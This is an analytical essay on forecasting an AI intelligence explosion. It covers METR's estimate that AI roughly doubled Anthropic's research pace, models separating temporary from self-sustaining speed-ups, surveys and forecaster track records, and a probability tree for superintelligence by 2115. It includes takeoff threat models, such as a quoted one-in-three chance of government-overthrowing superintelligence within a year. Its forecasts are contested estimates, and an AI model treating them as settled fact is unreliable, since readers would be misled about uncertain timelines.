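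Some outsiders read the public data differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024 and now covers METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when OpenAI introduced large-scale training for reasoning. Agents were then too weak to have caused that speed-up. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, so the company may have made the same gain a year later. If so, the whole industry has sped up twofold once, not twice in a row. METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer, which fits this reading. METR offers other explanations, including that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

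dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they also fit a single jump with the arrival of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump would then be a one-time gain from a bigger model, and only the steeper trend could come from AI's help with research.

These distinctions already matter for policy. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest research pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review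 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so the data cannot show whether the true figure is just above or below two.

### Temporary and self-sustaining speed-ups

Even if a twofold speed-up were certain, it would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. For example, a laboratory's software might double in efficiency every six months, with λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and a research staff that grows just fast enough to maintain that pace. If new AI tools then make everyone twice as productive, progress immediately becomes 1.6 times as fast. If the tools never improve, the extra speed fades because the laboratory uses up the easier ideas sooner.

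If AI instead takes over all the research and initially speeds up progress by the same amount, progress keeps accelerating because r is 1.4.

| Months after the change | Pace with a one-time gain in productivity | Pace with self-sustaining growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times the old pace | 1.6 times the old pace |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 1.1 | 16 |

The one-time gain eventually puts the laboratory about eight months ahead of its old schedule, and the lead then stays constant.

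Automation is usually gradual, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart. If AI takes over half of the work, then three-quarters, then nine-tenths, the largest possible speed-up of research rises from 2x to 4x to 10x. Progress may accelerate throughout those years, even if it would slow down again as soon as AI stopped taking over new tasks. At r = 1.4, AI would have to supply 71% of research labor for acceleration to sustain itself, and Anthropic's 26% is well below that. The two shares are measured differently, but the comparison suggests that any speed-up so far comes mostly from the spread of automation and does not yet sustain itself.

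The best evidence would come from a period when AI's share of the work stayed roughly constant. If progress then slowed back toward its old pace, the speed-up was temporary. A forecaster would also need the breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues want laboratories to report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. That finding is significant if correct, but METR could not publish the details about bottlenecks.

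### How long an observer may need

Progress also depends partly on luck. A steadily growing field may seem to accelerate when several good ideas arrive close together, and a few slow months may hide real acceleration. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) calculates how long it takes to tell steady growth from acceleration.

Li and colleagues replace the smooth growth equation with separate ideas that arrive at random times, each improving the software by the same percentage. The average wait for the next idea stays the same in steady exponential growth but shrinks after every idea in an explosion. Using an r of about 1.39 and software that at first doubles in about 4.5 months, they ask how many ideas an observer must see to distinguish the two with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

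| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the observer can tell | Pace of progress by then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | about 90 times | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small ideas, the randomness averages out and the observer can detect the acceleration early. If each idea doubles efficiency, the average wait shrinks by only about a quarter each time, which random variation can easily hide. By the time the observer has seen nine doublings, progress is already 11 times as fast, and the time left until efficiency becomes infinite in the model is probably between 0.85 and 2.8 months.

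The test is very generous to the observer, who sees every idea immediately and knows the original pace, when any acceleration would have begun and how strong it would be. An observer who did not know the original pace might need about 1.6 times as many ideas, although Li and colleagues have not proved this figure. If the observer did not know the strength of the acceleration either, no fixed number of ideas would be enough for every case, because an r barely above 1 looks almost exactly like steady growth.

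An explosion with such an r could also be very slow. Li and colleagues try a range for r based on Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the explosion still has a 15% chance of taking more than five years and a 7% chance of taking more than ten. They present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

Real observers can see how laboratories use AI, as well as the dates of ideas. But they mostly see finished models, a few times a year, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Industry totals can also appear to accelerate when each company is growing at a steady rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI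 companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster simply because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

### Measurements worth tracking

| Measurement | Makes an intelligence explosion more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of model improvement at each laboratory | It keeps rising over several generations without faster growth in compute | It falls back toward the old trend after a jump |
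| Share of all research work that AI completes unaided | It passes about 70%, including decisions about what to try next | It stalls because some kinds of task resist automation |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI labor, compared with gains in efficiency | Efficiency grows faster than total input, so r is above 1 | Efficiency grows more slowly than total input |
| Progress when compute for experiments is scarce | More AI labor makes up for the missing experiments | Progress falls roughly in line with the compute |
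| Time from one model generation to the next | It falls from months to weeks | It stays at several months |
| Share of code, agent hours and money spent on AI | Further rises add little evidence | A long decline would suggest that AI helps less than researchers expected |

Evidence on how research proceeds when compute is scarce is especially rare. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction, so the restriction was not a good test of how much research depends on experiments. A useful test would have to limit a laboratory's total compute.

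Most of these measurements would change a forecast for 2115 much less than a forecast of an explosion. If Anthropic's speed-up turned out to be temporary, an explosion within the next few years would look considerably less likely, but the company would still be improving its models at least as fast as it did in 2024. The share of work that AI completes matters more for 2115. If that share stopped rising for decades because AI could not learn to choose research directions or judge unfamiliar results, that would be a reason to doubt that AI will become superhuman by any route.

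## Comparing forecasters and their track records

METR published its findings about Anthropic in early November 2026, and within two weeks several well-known forecasters had moved their predicted dates for superintelligence years earlier. Many others stayed sceptical. The forecasts are hard to compare because each forecaster measures from a different starting event to a different endpoint. They are also hard to check because no takeoff forecast has yet reached its predicted date.

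### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The largest group to answer questions about takeoff is the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Each respondent saw at most one of three versions of the questions. In one version, 282 people estimated the chance that, once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow. The median was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Another 298 people estimated the chance that, after HLMI, machine intelligence would make the world's technology improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. The median was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

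The third version gave the argument for an explosion, which is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% thought the chance was about even, and 47% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely.

These answers describe a slow takeoff, especially since they count years only from HLMI. If the yearly chance is constant between the second year and the thirtieth, it is just under 3%, and the chance within three years of HLMI is about 13%.

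Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much shorter gap. In October 2025, the estimate from 332 forecasters for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 32.6 months (casens, 2021, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). For a related question about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, the estimate was 22.4 months, with a range of 5 to 159 months.

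The 32.6-month forecast fits badly with other Metaculus forecasts. Adding it to the median date for weak AGI at the time, September 2027, would put superintelligence in June 2030. But the median date for the first general AI system, which has to pass harder tests, was October 2033, more than three years after superintelligence would have arrived. Different people answer each question, and adding medians usually gives too early a date when very long delays are possible. Still, it is worth checking any one Metaculus number against the related ones before using it.

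In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023, a threefold acceleration. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

The deadline is demanding because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin before 2027, so progress would have to average three times its old pace across 2027 and 2028. In October 2026, METR's central estimate for Anthropic was twice the old pace, but that estimate covered only one company and used a different measure. Acceleration from any cause would count, but both groups thought hardware alone was unlikely to produce it.

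Participants also answered on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%. The experts' small change is odd, because they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The medians are fragile because there were eighteen participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

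The fourth wave of LEAP, in November and December 2025, was also about AI research, but the panelists forecast indicators instead of the intelligence explosion itself. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. A gain of 40% in five years is hard to reconcile with an explosion before then, so the typical expert presumably did not expect one, though a large minority may have.

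### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed takeoff forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The same group wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The model simulates progress through a series of milestones, of which three matter most here:

- An automated coder can replace a project's entire coding staff.
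- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It makes all human researchers obsolete.
- Superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

After the second milestone, the key quantity is the ratio of the time each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes to the time the previous doubling took, if only research taste improves. As in the growth equation, a ratio below 1 means acceleration. The median ratio is 1.2, which means each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but the ratio is below 1 in 38% of the simulations. Takeoff can still be fast when the ratio is above 1, because compute keeps growing in the model.

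With co-author Eli Lifland's preferred settings, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and automating the wider economy.

The December 2025 model corrected the one behind *AI 2027*. With median settings, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one forecasts it in December 2031. Two of the five years of delay came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had also in effect assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, a flaw it shared with Solomonoff's equations from forty years earlier. The group says that its modeling changes moved its forecasts more than new evidence did.

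METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a rival model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and gives similar dates. In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times larger by 2035. Both models extrapolate the same recent trends, so their agreement only modestly supports either.

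Forecast dates then became earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Less than eleven months earlier, Lifland's median for automated coding alone had been mid-2032.

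METR's report was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When the group kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

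Nearly all of these methods rely on METR's report or on what Anthropic has published about itself, so they provide little independent confirmation. If the true effect of AI is much smaller than 1.7, as METR's wide range allows, the group has kept the wrong simulations. If Anthropic's jump was a one-time gain, as some outsiders argue, the case for 2027 loses most of its support.

### The disagreement in November 2026

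In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said "at least the better part of a decade". After seeing AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, Patel thought AI research might go the same way. Patel also cites METR's report as evidence.

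This is a notable change because Patel had argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a reader who uses AI every day at work and complains that rapid progress is "not what I am seeing at all." Patel still thinks it naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. The new forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most office jobs, and on automated research then supplying the missing abilities.

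Paul Christiano, who used to think a slow ramp-up was more likely than runaway self-improvement, has become even more worried. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Christiano's forecast and the AI Futures Project's as reactions to the same METR report.

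Ege Erdil, who estimated r to be below 1 in his study of the chess engine Stockfish, debated Kokotajlo later that month. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that the difference is not huge and that civilization needs a plan either way.

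Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If we treat the two figures as forecasts of roughly the same event, the yearly chance is about 10% until the end of 2028 and then about 4% until 2040. So Erdil seems to think that the present acceleration may soon become self-reinforcing, but that if it doesn't, the remaining obstacles will probably take a long time to overcome.

| Forecaster and date | Clock starts at | Event | Forecast |
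|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | HLMI | Machines vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | HLMI | Technology improves dramatically faster, e.g. tenfold | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 (casens) | Weak AGI | First superintelligent AI | 32.6 months |
| Pilot survey, 2025 (METR) | No milestone | Two years at three times the 2018–2024 pace, before 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
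| Lifland, December 2025 (AI Futures Project) | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No milestone | AI that can automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Christiano, November 2026 (Patel) | No milestone | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 (Patel) | No milestone | Explosion yielding AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | Over 50% |
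| Erdil, November 2026 (Patel) | No milestone | The same | About 20% |

The researchers' answers imply a 13% chance that the gap is about three years or less, compared with a little over half on Metaculus and 60% in Lifland's forecast. Lifland measures the gap from a point well before HLMI, so the disagreement is larger than these numbers suggest. Part of it arises because Lifland's definition leaves out physical work, which the researchers' "all professions" includes.

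### When one in a million is justified

Today's forecasters mostly disagree about probabilities between 10% and 90%. In 2015, Scott Alexander replied on the blog Slate Star Codex to objectors who put the probability at one in a million. In experiments with true-or-false questions, people who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time. Those who put their chance of error at one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time, which is about 50,000 times as often as they expect.

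A forecaster who is 99.9999% confident in a prediction about the next century's technology should expect to be wrong once in a million such predictions. At 25 to a page, a million predictions would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. Experts who deny that something can be done have a poor record. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he and his brother flew two years later.

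Alexander also points to possibilities that the objectors had probably not considered. If there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce thousands of people cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1% chance that they could then build human-level AI within the century, this route alone gives a chance of one in 10,000. An objector who rejects both figures has to defend much lower ones in genetics as well as in computing.

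Some extreme probabilities are still reasonable. A lottery player can put the odds against winning at a million to one because the number of tickets is known. For Pythagoras' theorem, Alexander imagines about 5,000 equally well-checked theorems, known for an average of 200 years each and never disproved. That makes a million theorem-years without a failure, so he concludes that the failure rate is below one per million theorem-years. This is slightly too strong, because zero failures in n independent trials only shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is three per million.

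By the same rule, the objectors would have needed about three million comparable predictions about a century of technology, all of them correct, to support a probability of one in a million. A perfect record of 300 predictions would support only 1%, and the actual record is not perfect.

A very low probability can also be right when the event is very specific. About 32,500 days remain until the end of 2115, so the chance that superintelligence first appears on a given day is, on average, below one in 32,500. The arrival of superhuman AI at any time before 2116 is a much broader event, and it could happen in several ways.

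An extreme starting probability also makes it hard to learn from evidence. To move from one in a million to 80%, the odds have to rise by a factor of about four million. That takes about 22 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if superhuman AI is coming as if it is not. Alexander's argument applies equally to someone who is 99.9999% sure that superhuman AI will arrive, but it does not help anyone choose between 20% and 80%.

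### How recent forecasts turned out

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to forecast near-term events as well as catastrophes. When it later compared the near-term forecasts with what happened, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

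The LEAP experts underestimated progress again in the fourth wave. Their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of the 15 problems and earlier models had solved 3 between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

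People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI scored 421 forecasters, most of whom the AI Digest had recruited through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | Value at the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
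| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

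The forecasters were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. The starting revenue figure they saw was months out of date, which explains only part of the error.

Todd compared groups of forecasters in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most over the previous eighteen months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much, since what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Less than two years later, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. Todd's own forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was higher than most, but AI had scored 94% by September.

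*AI 2027* was among the more accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, the world in November 2026 would roughly match June 2026 in the scenario. But Lifland and colleagues say that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario, which would match April 2027, ten months later than the measurable predictions suggest.

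Some AI forecasts have been about right, and others have been too early. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed AI researchers' 2016 forecasts of 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, which was much too early. The errors that Todd describes come from a period when progress sped up, so anyone who applies the same correction to every future forecast is assuming that progress will keep speeding up.

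### Why benchmark errors may not carry over

A forecaster can be wrong about benchmarks and right about an intelligence explosion, or the reverse. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on the 2025 questions. A result favors one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. If a believer in an explosion and a sceptic both gave a 50% chance that AI would score at least 40% on FrontierMath, the result of 40.7% gives neither a reason to adopt the other's view.

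In an example from Epoch AI, Erdil argued for timelines of several decades, while Lifland expected AGI around 2031. One crucial disagreement was over how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward general AI. RE-Bench, for instance, is meant to track AI research, but its tasks, like those behind the time-horizon measurements, are much tidier than real research, so a high score does not show that AI can do the research by itself.

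The cause of a forecasting error also matters. If scores rose faster than expected because laboratories bought more compute, forecasters have learned little about r. If scores rose faster with the same research input, the returns are probably higher than forecasters thought, and an explosion is more likely. Forecasters cannot tell which happened from benchmark scores alone.

Todd's benchmark forecasts were too slow largely because of doubt in early 2025 about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so each miss does not count as a separate error. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

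A record of underestimating AI is still a good reason to expect automated research sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect a shorter gap between automated research and superintelligence. Under its old settings, the AI Futures Model gave a 4% probability to an effect that METR's report implies had already happened. This is the closest thing to a test of takeoff forecasts, and it counts against those settings, but it is a single observation that depends on a disputed estimate.

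### How the format changes the answer

The answer format of a survey question can affect a forecast more than the respondent's knowledge does. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

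A likely explanation is that percentages draw people toward whole numbers between 1 and 100, and examples of freak accidents draw them toward tiny fractions. Averaging the two medians does not solve the problem. The ordinary average is 2.5% and the geometric average is about 1 in 17,000, and there is no particular reason to think either is what people really believe.

The effect of format is largest for events that respondents consider very unlikely. If someone puts superhuman AI by 2115 at 80%, no change of format could double that figure, but it could change the remaining 20% by a much larger factor. Forecasts of catastrophe are more sensitive to format. The menu in the 2015 calculator probably influenced the answers of anyone who had no firm opinion.

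The post also criticizes a LEAP question with three scenarios for 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. On average they expected 23% to choose "rapid", and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But one panelist might see a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid", while another is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will. If both report the average share they expect, both will answer 23% despite their very different beliefs.

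The institute changed its wording in December 2025. A survey co-author defended the method, saying it lets the organizers reward accurate predictions. The co-author also replied that the extinction result is about measuring very small probabilities, which is a narrower problem than question wording in general.

The critic also thought the slow scenario assumed far too much progress and would pull answers upward. In that scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours. A year later, AI agents often finish software tasks of that length, so this part of the scenario no longer looks aggressive. Still, the lack of an option for near-stagnation may have influenced the panel.

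### Corrections to apply

- Restate each forecast with the same starting point, end point and deadline before comparing it with another. A gap measured from an automated coder includes years that a gap measured from HLMI leaves out. Also check whether the forecaster assumed that nobody slows AI down.
- Count shared evidence once. Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project all drew on METR's report, so their forecasts are closer to one update than to three.
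- Correct dates by the forecaster's own record. If progress runs at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an event twelve months ahead in the scenario takes sixteen. For a company leader's promise, multiply the time by a number between one and three. For superforecasters and academic panels, move near-term dates earlier, but leave the probability of "never" alone unless there is a separate reason to change it.
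- Treat large revisions as a sign of uncertainty. Lifland's dates moved by about five years in less than one, so a range of only two or three years around the latest date is probably too narrow.
- For any probability below 1% or above 99%, name the record or the count of cases that supports it. If there is none, use a less extreme number.
- Ask for small probabilities both as a percentage and as "1 in X". If the answers differ by more than a factor of ten, break the event into steps and estimate those instead.

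## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A probability tree can combine estimates about automated research, its returns and the obstacles to takeoff into two forecasts, one for an intelligence explosion by 2115 and one for superintelligence by then. The illustrative inputs used here are broadly in line with published estimates, but another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The forecasts themselves are less informative than how much each one changes when an input changes.

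### One tree, two forecasts

The tree asks whether AI becomes able to do nearly all AI research by 2115 and, if it does, whether an intelligence explosion follows before the deadline. It needs five inputs:

- a = 85%, the chance that AI can do nearly all AI research by 2115. Extending the LEAP panel's AGI forecast to 2115 gives about the same figure.
- e = 40%, the chance that an explosion follows if AI can do that research.
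- x = 97%, the chance of superintelligence by 2115 if there is an explosion.
- y = 80%, the chance of superintelligence by 2115 if AI can do the research but no explosion follows.
- z = 10%, the chance of superintelligence by 2115 if AI never becomes able to do nearly all AI research.

The two forecasts are then:

P(explosion) = a × e

P(superintelligence) = a × [e × x + (1 − e) × y] + (1 − a) × z

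| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of superintelligence on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, then an explosion | 0.85 × 0.40 = 34% | 97% | 33.0% |
| Automated research, no explosion | 0.85 × 0.60 = 51% | 80% | 40.8% |
| No automated research | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 75.3% |

The forecast is a 34% chance of an intelligence explosion and about a 75% chance of superintelligence. The branch without an explosion contributes 42.3 percentage points to the superintelligence estimate, and the branch with one contributes 33.0. If superintelligence exists in 2115, the chance that an explosion came first is therefore 33.0/75.3, or about 44%.

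Since e is a conditional probability, a forecaster has to assume automated research when estimating it. Without that assumption, an estimate of how likely an explosion is would depend on a as well as e. METR (2025) included the assumption in part of its pilot survey.

The 97% estimate accounts for explosions that stop early. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, this happens and AI needs more compute to reach superintelligence. With a 2115 deadline, there would usually be decades to supply it.

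The 80% corresponds to a slow takeoff. On the LEAP panel's dates, a forecaster would get 80% by assuming that superintelligence takes about 39 years to follow AGI. Research could achieve a lot in that time even without accelerating. The leading companies now employ thousands of top researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions.

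The 10% is probably too high, since it would be strange if a superintelligence excelled in almost every domain but not in AI research. Setting z to zero lowers the total by only 1.5 points, to about 74%.

### Changing the chance of an explosion

If e falls to 10% and nothing else changes, the explosion forecast falls to 8.5% and the superintelligence forecast to about 71%. If e rises to 70%, the explosion forecast rises to 59.5% and the superintelligence forecast to about 80%. Between these two values of e, the explosion forecast changes by 51 percentage points and the superintelligence forecast by less than nine.

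With the other inputs fixed, the superintelligence formula simplifies to:

P(superintelligence) = 0.695 + 0.1445 × e

Even a forecaster who is certain that no explosion will happen gets 69.5%, and one who is certain that an explosion will follow automated research gets 84%. Changing e affects the total only through the difference between x and y, which is 17 points.

The forecasts with and without an intelligence explosion differ little because the deadline is so far away. Suppose AI can do nearly all AI research by 2040 and, without an explosion, superintelligence has the same chance of arriving each year after that. A yearly chance of about 2.1% would give an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2115, but only a 19% chance by 2050.

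If the exponent on AI ability in Ord's growth equation is ½, ability grows with the square of time, which is well short of exponential growth. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, the opposite of an intelligence explosion. Even so, if the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 75 years and could still happen by 2115.

The other inputs deserve more attention if the main goal is to forecast superintelligence. The table shows how much each forecast changes when one input shifts by ten percentage points.

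| Input changed by 10 points | Explosion forecast moves by | Superintelligence forecast moves by |
|---|---|---|
| a, AI can do nearly all AI research | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| e, an explosion follows | 8.5 points | 1.4 points |
| x, superintelligence after an explosion | 0 | 3.4 points |
| y, superintelligence without one | 0 | 5.1 points |
| z, superintelligence without automated research | 0 | 1.5 points |

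Better measurements of r mainly improve the estimate of e, so they help a lot in forecasting an explosion. But evidence about whether AI can learn to do all of AI research, or about what slow progress can achieve, matters much more for forecasting superintelligence by 2115.

### When the branches share a cause

Changing e alone is legitimate only if the reason for changing it has no effect on the other inputs. Someone may doubt an explosion because each improvement makes the next one very hard to find. That difficulty would also hold back slow progress, so y has to fall as well as e. With e at 10% and y at 50% instead of 80%, the calculation becomes:

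0.85 × (0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.50) + 0.15 × 0.10 = 48%

The explosion forecast is still 8.5%, but the superintelligence forecast has fallen from 71% to 48%. Most of the fall from the original 75% therefore comes from slower ordinary progress.

Other reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion affect the forecast differently. Three hypothetical sceptics could all put the probability of an explosion, e, at 10% and still differ by 20 percentage points or more on the probability of superintelligence by 2115.

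| Why an explosion is unlikely | a | e | y | Explosion | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and building chips take too long | 85% | 10% | 80% | 8.5% | 71% |
| Improvements become very hard to find | 85% | 10% | 50% | 8.5% | 48% |
| Some research tasks resist automation for decades | 65% | 10% | 70% | 6.5% | 51% |

A shortage of data could instead lower x. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can test changes to AI software quickly and learn from the results, while fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments. So even after an explosion in AI research, AI might not be superintelligent in other fields for some time. Lowering x from 97% to 80% in the original tree reduces the superintelligence forecast to about 70%.

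A shared cause does not make the original 75% wrong, because the 80% for y is supposed to be an average over everything that might be true if no explosion happens, including very difficult research. Suppose there is a 20% chance that research is very hard, in which case e is 10% and y is 50%. If it is not very hard, e is 47.5% and y is about 93%. These numbers average out to the original inputs, and the total is still 75%. But a forecaster would move to 48% after learning that research was very hard, or to 82% after learning that it was not.

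In this version, if AI can do nearly all AI research and no explosion follows, the chance that research is very hard rises from 20% to 30%. A forecaster who later sees this happen should therefore lower the estimate for slow progress too.

Tadepalli's simulation has a milder form of the same problem. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. Multiplying these gives about 48%, but both conditions hold in 49% of draws. The difference arises because both returns are divided by the growth of research input, so both are higher in draws where input grows slowly. The error from multiplying is small only because the simulation's other inputs cause most of the variation.

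People are often unsure how strong such connections are. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them which events by 2030 would change their minds. The organizers presumed these events were not independent but had no measure of how closely they were related, so they could not tell how participants would react to a combination of them.

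### The same comparison for 2040

A nearer deadline makes speed much more important. For 2040, suppose that a is 50%, x is 85%, y is 15% and z is 1%. Keeping e at the same three values simplifies the comparison, although an explosion would have less time to begin.

| e | Explosion by 2040 | Superintelligence by 2040 | Explosion by 2115 | Superintelligence by 2115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 71% |
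| 40% | 20% | 22% | 34% | 75% |
| 70% | 35% | 32.5% | 59.5% | 80% |

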